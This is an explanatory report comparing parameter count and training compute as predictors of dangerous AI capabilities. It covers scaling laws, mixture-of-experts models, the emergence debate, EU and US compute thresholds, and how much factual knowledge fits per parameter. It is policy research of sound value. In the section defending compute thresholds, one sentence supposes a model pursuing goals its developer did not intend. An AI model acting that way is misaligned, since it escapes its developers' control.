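# Does Parameter Count or Training Compute Better Predict Dangerous AI Capabilities?

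## Parameters, training compute and what is being predicted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Some of these models may now be capable enough to help a person build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Testing for such abilities is slow and expensive, so governments and AI companies want a measure, known before testing, that identifies the models most in need of it. The two main candidates are the number of parameters in the model and the amount of computation used to train it, which some laws already use. For several years the two rose and fell together, so it made little difference which one a regulator chose, but changes in how developers build models have weakened that relationship.

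### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A parameter, or weight, is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training starts from roughly random values and adjusts them step by step to improve the model's predictions. A model's total parameter count is how many of these numbers it has, which in large models is hundreds of billions or more.

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early study of how models improve with size, used a collection of 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training compute is the total number of operations in a training run, not a speed, although chip makers use nearly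 the same abbreviation for operations per second.

Training has two main stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes pre-training as the stage in which a model is trained to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and so learns the structure of language and a great deal about the world. Post-training is everything after that. Developers teach the model to follow instructions and often use reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model when it succeeds at a task.

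Two approximations turn these terms into numbers, and both go back to Kaplan and colleagues. When a model processes a token, each weight in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per weight. Training includes that same forward pass plus a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and costs about twice as much. That adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6:

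- Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Inference is the use of a model after training, and the next part explains the word "active". The approximations ignore the compute needed for attention, the process that relates each token to all the earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of the text. It was small for the 1,024-token passages that Kaplan and colleagues used, but it can be large today. The Kimi Team (2025) calculated in *Kimi K2* that, for a text of 128,000 tokens, doubling the number of attention units in their model from 64 to 128 would raise inference compute by 83%. The second formula therefore gives only a minimum for long documents and long chains of reasoning.

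### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. In each layer, many parallel sub-networks, called experts, replace one large block of weights. A small component called the router scores every expert, only the few with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Different experts may process the next token.

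Active parameters are the weights that process any one token. The formulas use them because they are the ones that require computation. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, also uses active parameters to estimate the training compute of published models. Using total parameters instead would overstate the compute of some current models more than thirtyfold.

That leaves four separate quantities. Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters determine how much compute each token takes, as Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026) explain in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*. Training compute depends on active parameters and also on how much text the developer used, so two models of identical design can differ tenfold in training compute. Inference compute depends on how long the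 model runs, which is partly the user's decision. The same model, with the same weights, can answer at once or write thousands of tokens of reasoning first. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) estimates that the cumulative cost of running models is comparable to the cost of training them, and sometimes higher.

### Two models that the measures rank in opposite orders

Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each expert layer has 384 experts, of which the router selects 8 per token, plus one more that is always on. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a dense model. Moonshot AI and Meta trained the two models on almost the same amount of text.

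| | Kimi K2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion | 405 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 15.5 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × active × tokens) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Inference compute per token (2 × active) | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP |

The Llama Team's own figure for training compute is also 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the approximation does well here. Kimi K2 has more than two and a half times as many parameters as Llama and used about a thirteenth of the compute. A regulator who ranked models by size would look at Kimi K2 first, and one who ranked them by training compute would look at Llama first. (Both compute figures cover pre-training only. Kimi K2 also went through a substantial round of reinforcement learning, which the formula misses.)

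On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Llama scored 51.1%, while Kimi K2 scored 75.1% on the test's "Diamond" subset. This is weak evidence that parameter count predicts ability better than training compute, because Kimi K2 also benefited from a year of progress in data and training methods. The test measures ordinary science knowledge and reasoning, which is at best a stand-in for a dangerous capability.

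Controlled experiments are more informative, and they suggest that the weights a model doesn't use for a given token still affect its performance. The Kimi Team trained small models with a fixed number of active parameters and found that adding experts consistently improved predictions. A model that used one expert in eight needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same quality as a model that used one in 48. Liew and colleagues trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed number of tokens. Total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation in how well the models predicted text, while active parameters alone explained 64%. Because the number of tokens was fixed, training compute was proportional to active parameters, so total parameter count was a better predictor than training compute. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and the experiment measured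 only how well they predicted ordinary web text. Jha and colleagues studied memorization by training models on the same text many times, and found that the damage from overfitting tracked total parameters rather than active ones.

The gap between total and active parameters does not appear to be closing. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. It has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page.

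### Why dense models hid the question

A dense model's total and active parameter counts are the same. If a developer trains every model in a dense family on the same amount of text, training compute is proportional to parameter count. OpenAI trained each size of GPT-3 (2020) on about 300 billion tokens. The 175-billion-parameter version was 13.5 times as large as the 13-billion version and took 13.5 times the compute, so comparisons within the family could not show which of the two was responsible for an improvement. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plotted abilities against both measures and got curves of similar shape for this reason. It also warned that mixture-of-experts models would not follow this pattern.

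DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla were one well-known exception among dense models. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla 70 billion, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on far more text, so both took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. In the list that Wei and colleagues compiled, each first rose above guessing on roughly half the subjects of MMLU, a broad exam-style test, at that level of compute. The two models therefore reached this threshold at the same training compute, despite a fourfold difference in parameter count. This is only one pair of models, and the test is again of ordinary knowledge.

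### Loss, capability and danger

Parameter count and training compute predict pretraining loss better than they predict anything else. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text after its first training stage. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a power law, a curve on which each doubling of a resource cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters lowered it by about 5%, provided nothing else limited the model's performance. The trend held across several orders of magnitude with no visible jumps.

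A dangerous capability is the ability to cause serious harm, or to give real help to someone trying to cause it. Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than with other available means, such as a search engine or a textbook. A model that recites facts found in any library may provide very little uplift. A threshold is a value of some measure above which a law or a company's safety framework requires tests, reports or safeguards. Thresholds based on parameter count or training compute rely on three inferences: from the measure to loss, from loss to general ability, and from general ability to uplift. Most published research concerns the first two.

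### The dispute over emergence

Surprises may come from the second link. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Arithmetic is the standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) collects figures in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

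Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mostly from how researchers score answers. If an answer counts as correct only when all *L* of its tokens are correct, and each token is right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct answer is about *p* to the power *L*. If *p* rises gradually with scale, the score for a long answer stays near zero over a wide range of scales and then rises sharply. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with scale instead. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities recorded on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, likewise treat nonlinear scoring as a source of apparent emergence.

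Critics have replied that the gentler scoring can hide what matters. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. There is also evidence of jumps without all-or-nothing scoring. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a small model at five sizes, ten times each from different random starting points. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, they tracked a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct next token. This probability stayed close to zero and then rose sharply within a short stretch of training. The timing of the rise varied between runs, and some of the smaller models never showed it. On the repetition task, all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest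 sizes.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that overall loss can fall smoothly even if each ability arrives abruptly, because the loss averages over a great many abilities that arrive at different times. However, Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of several thousand public models on twelve benchmarks that found uneven but continuous change and no sharp transitions.

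The two sides differ less on predicting danger than their argument suggests. If a task has twenty steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time. The improvement per step is modest and may well be foreseeable, but it takes the model from usually failing to usually succeeding. Many harmful projects seem to have this structure. An intrusion, for example, fails if its last step fails. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the model gets no second attempts, so a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better.

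The sides do disagree on what an evaluator could do about it. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, measuring how well weaker models do on each step of a task should give some warning of what stronger models will be able to complete. If the leaps that Baherwani and colleagues saw also occur in large models and on harder skills, models may gain the ability to do individual steps suddenly too. Neither group tested a dangerous capability, and their evidence comes from arithmetic, benchmark questions and pattern copying.

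### Three views

Wei and colleagues suspected that multi-step reasoning might require enough layers to carry out the steps, while answering factual questions from memory might require enough parameters to store the facts. The current disagreement is much broader, and there are three competing views.

- Training compute is the best single predictor of dangerous capability, because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training text in one number that follows general ability.
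- Knowledge and reasoning need separate predictors, since stored knowledge follows total parameters, at some number of bits per parameter (the factual information a model stores for each weight), while reasoning follows the computation spent on each answer.
- Training methods and data now matter more than either measure, because post-training and algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute, can make a small and cheap model as dangerous as a large one.

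## The case for training compute as the main predictor

The two fullest defences of training compute as a regulatory measure share an author, the AI governance researcher Lennart Heim. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), published in a law journal, reaches much the same conclusion. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm, and neither paper claims that it measures danger. Heim and Koessler favour it because better proxies are much harder to measure, particularly before a model exists.

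Heim and Koessler's case for compute as a predictor, like the case for any compute threshold, depends on three links: from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to harm. Only the first link has a precise mathematical form. The harm could come from misuse or from a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Heim and Koessler add that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, which makes any failure more harmful.

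### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to resources such as parameters and training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found a power law for training compute as well as for parameters, provided the developer picks a sensible model size for the compute budget. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

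What counts as a sensible size turned out to be the harder question. A developer with a fixed budget can afford a larger model only by training it on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted their losses with this equation:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

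Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. Under a fixed compute budget, doubling *N* halves *D*, so one of these terms shrinks as the other grows. At the best split, a small shift in either direction no longer lowers the total loss.

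The two exponents were close, and if they are equal, the best *N* and *D* both grow as the square root of compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. If Hoffmann and colleagues were right, the largest models of the time were too big for the amount of text used to train them.

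### How parameter count misleads, and how compute can too

DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, which used about the same training compute, provide a test of this idea. Gopher was trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly one per parameter, while Chinchilla, a quarter of its size, was trained on 1.4 trillion, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla did better on almost every test and beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU. It also outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only about 270 billion tokens, so a regulator who ranked the three models by size would have put the strongest last.

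Training compute predicts these results better than parameter count does, but imperfectly. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, and Megatron-Turing NLG used more (about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP against Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³), yet Chinchilla outperformed both. The tests measured ordinary knowledge and language ability, so they are at best proxies for dangerous capability.

More recent small models depart from the optimal split in the other direction. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which cover the EU's AI Act, estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has about a sixth as many parameters (600 million) but took about 1.7 times as much compute (1.3 × 10²³ FLOP), because its developer trained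 it on 36 trillion tokens.

The Commission gives no test scores for these models, so the comparison shows only that the two measures can disagree. Hoffmann's equation suggests that compute overstates the smaller model's capability here. That model was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, 3,000 times Chinchilla's ratio. With the same compute, its developer could have trained a model of about 33 billion parameters on 660 billion tokens, and the equation implies that this model would have had a lower loss. Developers accept the inefficiency because a small model is much cheaper to run.

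Training compute therefore limits how capable a model can be with a given method, though a developer may fall well short of that limit. This makes a compute threshold suitable for screening. If the limit holds, a model far below the threshold cannot be very capable, and developers of weak models above it will do some unnecessary testing.

The weak point is the condition "with a given method". Heim and Koessler include the same condition, writing that compute is directly related to capability for a given architecture and training algorithm. Mixture-of-experts designs change the architecture, and in small controlled experiments by Liew and colleagues, total parameters predicted loss better than training compute did. Training algorithms also improve, and Heim and Koessler expect this to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

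### One general factor behind many tests

A single number can predict many different abilities only if those abilities rise together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) provides some of the best evidence that they mostly do. The paper uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to assign each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The predicted score is an S-shaped function of slope × (capability − difficulty), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

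The fit was good where there were enough data. The average R², the share of variation that the prediction accounts for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures are somewhat inflated because the scores being predicted were also used to estimate each model's capability.

Ho and colleagues also used data from outside the 38 benchmarks to check whether their capability number predicts a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line from the capability number to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models and keeping the rest for validation, and report an R² of 0.85. With single benchmarks as predictors, the median R² was 0.62. Combining many tests appears to capture something general that most individual tests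 measure only partly.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. These differences probably arose because Anthropic and Google DeepMind trained their models for different things. If so, a developer who concentrates on code could produce a model that is better at hacking than its general capability suggests, although the study did not test this.

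The study also deliberately left training compute out of the calculation. Its results support the claim that abilities rise together, but by themselves they are not evidence for or against compute being the cause.

Defenders of compute can cite *Safetywashing* by Ren and colleagues (2024) as evidence for that connection. The paper derived a general capability score from ordinary benchmarks and compared it with scores on safety tests. Many of these correlated with both general capability and training compute. One of the tests was WMDP, which uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Models with higher general capability scores answered more of its questions correctly.

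The WMDP result is the most direct evidence about danger in this line of research, but it is still indirect, because choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than guiding a person through a laboratory procedure. The result also can't show that compute is a better predictor than parameter count, because most openly available models at the time were dense and the two measures generally rose together.

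### What a regulator can measure, and when

Prediction is only half of the argument. A government that wants to act before a model is released, or even before it exists, needs a quantity that someone can calculate at that stage. Training compute qualifies because large training runs take planning. A developer has to reserve the chips in advance and can estimate the total from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved

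The Commission offers this hardware-based calculation as an alternative to the 6 × parameters × tokens formula. In its example, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, the total comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The calculation doesn't require access to the model, its code or its training data. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out chips, could check a developer's figure without learning its secrets.

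Another advantage of compute is that few organisations can afford large amounts of it, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies almost automatically. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about a thousand of these chips for a year, and one of 10²⁶ about ten thousand. Real runs achieve perhaps half of full speed and so need about twice as many, although newer chips are several times faster. A developer can get under the threshold by using less compute, but the model will usually be less capable.

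Parameter count shares some of these advantages. A developer chooses it before training begins and can state it exactly. However, it is a poor guide to the cost of a run, and a threshold based on it is easier to get around, since a developer can train a smaller model for longer. The Commission prefers compute because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples, so one threshold can cover both.

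Capability tests come closer to measuring what regulators care about, but they require a finished or nearly finished model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from late 2024, argues that without some first filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which large companies could afford but start-ups could not. The piece proposes setting the threshold just above the compute of models already known to be safe, testing every model that crosses it, and raising the threshold if the tests find nothing dangerous. Restrictions would depend on the test results rather than on compute.

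Heim and Koessler make a similar proposal. Crossing a compute threshold would oblige a developer to notify the government and evaluate the model's capabilities, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They would allow some precautions to apply from the start, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues also describe the threshold as a filter that picks out models for further scrutiny. They add that courts might use compute even where no law mentions it, for example as evidence that a developer should have foreseen a harm.

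This approach works best for dangers that appear first in the models with the most compute. Transformer based its case on the observation that the leading language models had consistently taken the most compute to train. That pattern is less secure now, since Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Transformer also explicitly set aside what to do when a dangerous capability later spreads to smaller models.

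### The European Union's thresholds

The EU's AI Act uses compute at two levels. The lower one, which decides whether a model counts as "general-purpose", started from a parameter count. Recital 98, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. Under the Commission's guidelines, which convert this to compute, a model is presumed general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. For a model with exactly one billion parameters, that corresponds to training on almost 17 trillion tokens. The criterion is only indicative, and a model that can do nothing but transcribe speech falls outside the definition however much compute it took to train.

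The higher level, "systemic risk", brings duties to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Article 51 of the Act applies it to models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk) describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and says the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in October 2026, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), which also cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly known models at or above that level by June 2025.

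A developer must estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. That error is fairly small compared with the growth in training compute. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year, which means it grew 30% in less than three months.

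A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can rebut the presumption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark results and details such as architecture and parameter count. It can't rebut the presumption by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and Annex XIII lists seven criteria for doing so. The first is the number of parameters. The others are the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, reach among businesses, and the number of registered end-users.

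"High-impact" is a relative standard, which makes it an awkward measure of dangerous capability. The Act defines it as matching or exceeding the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level will change as models improve. A model could therefore leave the category because competitors had overtaken it, even though it would help an attacker as much as before.

### The American state laws

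President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that exceeded the same threshold and whose training compute cost more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it.

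California's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data, designed for general use and trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only if the developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so a small company could train a model far above the compute threshold and avoid them. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may also come to pose catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*).

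New York's RAISE Act originally combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a threshold of $100 million in compute costs. Negotiators dropped the cost threshold and adopted California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

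Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Apart from the audits, the legislature modelled the act largely on the California and New York laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Like those laws, it applies to frontier models and places most obligations on developers with revenue above $500 million. It takes effect at the start of 2027, but many of the obligations begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

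### What counts as training compute

The thresholds in the EU, California and New York are harder to compare than the numbers suggest, because the definitions of training compute differ.

| Law | Threshold | What counts | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP, indicative | Compute that directly updates the weights | Generates language, or images or video from text |
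| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Pre-training, fine-tuning, private synthetic data and, as a rule, all other compute that adds to capability | None |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Revenue above $500 million for large developers |

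The EU's definition of training compute for systemic risk is the most detailed. If a developer uses a model to write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the developer makes the examples publicly accessible. Compute spent on safety tests does not count, and neither does compute for failed experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge. The guidelines also exclude the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. A distilled model can therefore benefit from a parent trained with a great deal of compute while its own official total stays low.

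Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training compute. They argued that the established scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute (14% in the largest typical case they knew of), and that many companies may fine-tune the same model. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If post-training adds 14% to a model's compute but helps as much as a fivefold increase, even a law that counts every operation would record only the 14%. Counting post-training compute helps more when developers use a large share of their compute for reinforcement learning.

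Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the American threshold. Kimi K2's pre-training took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so later training and synthetic data would have to add more than twice that amount before the EU's presumption applied. Yet Kimi K2 did much better than Llama on hard science questions. The Commission could still designate Kimi K2 as a systemic-risk model under Annex XIII, where its trillion parameters would fall under the first criterion.

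## How much knowledge a model's parameters can hold

On the second view, recall of facts scales with total parameters, and only reasoning scales with the computation spent on each answer. If that is right, Kimi K2, with its trillion parameters, deserves more attention than its modest training compute alone would warrant. The evidence on facts comes from training small models on invented information and quizzing large released models on obscure real information. None of it concerns hazardous knowledge, so it is only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities.

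### Why a model has to store a fact

A model that has learned to add can work out sums that never appeared in its training text. No such skill yields the year in which a small museum opened. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calls facts of this kind incompressible, because a model can't derive them from a rule or from other facts. It can narrow the options, since a founding year probably falls between 1500 and 2025. That still leaves about 500 candidates, and singling one out takes about 9 bits. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and nine of them distinguish 2⁹ = 512 possibilities.)

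A counting argument gives the minimum size of a model that stores a given number of facts. Suppose a model has to learn *N* facts, each with *T* equally likely answers. There are *T*ᴺ possible sets of answers, and the model needs a different setting of its weights to get each set entirely right. Its weights must therefore hold at least *N* × log₂ *T* bits. A million founding years need about 9 million bits, and no improvement in training can reduce that. Experiments are needed to find out how close real models come to using all the space in their weights.

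### Two bits per parameter

The best-known measurement, in *Physics of Language Models* by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), used biographies of invented people. A program drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun at random from fixed lists, then wrote them up in ordinary English sentences. The lists allowed about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so each person's details contained 47.6 bits of information, plus between 4 and 14 for the name, depending on how many people there were. Because the draws were random, a model could get them right only by remembering them.

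Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 to 10 million such people. They then calculated how much each model had learned from its loss, counting only the tokens that carried a fact:

Bits per parameter = *N* × [(log₂ *N*₀ − name loss) + (log₂ *S*₀ − attribute loss)] ÷ *P*

Here *N* is the number of people, *N*₀ the number of possible names, *S*₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes and *P* the number of parameters. Both losses are measured in bits per person. A model that assigns probability 1 to every correct attribute has an attribute loss of zero and scores the full 47.6 bits, while a model that assigns equal probability to all the combinations scores zero.

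When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Changing the depth or width made little difference, and neither did removing the feed-forward layers, where many researchers had thought facts were stored. The models could also use what they had stored, since after further training on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

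A model can store two bits of knowledge per parameter under good conditions, but capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter with only 100 exposures to each fact. At that same number of exposures, capacity for the useful facts dropped twentyfold when seven-eighths of the training text described other random people, drawn from a pool so large that most appeared at most once. Raising the exposures to 1,000 recovered most of the loss. So did adding a special marker at the start of each useful passage, which cut the loss from twentyfold to twofold. Total parameters therefore limit how much a model can store, while data and training compute determine how close it gets to that limit.

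Capacity also depends on the precision of the weights. Developers often shrink a finished model by quantisation, which means rounding each weight to fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that going from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on capacity, while going to 4 cut it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports a related effect in ordinary language, where small models still wrote rare words after severe quantisation but could no longer define them. A parameter count can therefore overstate how much knowledge a heavily compressed model still holds.

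### Separating parameters from computation

These results all come from dense models, so they can't separate the effect of parameters from that of compute. Allen-Zhu and Li separated the two with a mixture-of-experts model that had 32 experts per layer and used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token. If only active parameters determined how much a model can store, capacity per total parameter should have fallen about elevenfold. It fell by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000 exposures and 1.5 at 100.

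If the same rule held for today's models, Kimi K2 could store about 1.6 trillion bits and Llama 3.1 405B about 0.8 trillion, although Kimi K2's pre-training used a thirteenth of the compute. The ranking is more reliable than the figures, which are extrapolated from models with at most half a billion parameters to one with a trillion, and from 32 experts per layer to Kimi K2's 384.

Looped models provide the opposite test because they pass each token through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding weights. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared models of 1 million to 40 million parameters that made either one pass or four. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter. Four passes take roughly four times the training compute for the same amount of text, but the extra compute did not increase storage. This is the clearest evidence that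 storage capacity depends on parameters rather than compute, and *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (November 2026) still cites it alongside the 2-bit figure.

Results on ordinary text are less absolute. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) tested how well looped and non-looped models trained with equal compute recalled real facts. The non-looped models did best at every level of compute, and their lead generally grew as the looped models used more loops. However, the paper also estimates that repeated passes make up for some of the missing parameters, even on recall. More computation can apparently still help somewhat when a model has stored far less knowledge than its parameters can hold.

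### A higher figure from random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of 64 tokens. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorizing them.

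Morris and colleagues measured memorization through compression. The more probability a model assigns to a string, the fewer bits it takes to encode the string using the model. They counted the bits saved, out of the string's full 704, as the amount the model had memorized. Models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, total memorization levelled off, and the researchers took the highest total as the model's capacity. Training with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision did not increase capacity.

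Morris and colleagues describe the earlier 2-bit figure as an estimate made through quantisation, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the loss and tested quantisation separately. The difference in data probably explains more of the gap. Every token in a random string counts towards the total, whereas a biography consists mostly of ordinary words, and the capacity a model uses to learn English and sentence patterns isn't counted. Allen-Zhu and Li saw a small effect of this kind when models trained on only one wording of each person's biography used some capacity to store the wording. Training length may also contribute. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings in each, which repeated every string in a million-string dataset about 2,000 times.

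*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels and found a much lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, which it describes as the most its models achieved and not an upper limit. The number of bits per parameter therefore varies more than fourfold with the set-up, but in all three experiments capacity rose roughly in proportion to parameter count. That is enough to rank models by how much they could store. Working out whether a particular body of facts would fit in a particular model also requires the number of bits per parameter, and 2 is the better guide for facts that a model can use in answers.

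When Morris and colleagues switched to ordinary web text, their models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, the models memorized less about each passage and began to learn general patterns. A model trained on trillions of tokens shares its capacity between facts and skills, so bits per parameter give only an upper limit on the facts it can hold.

### Obscure questions for real models

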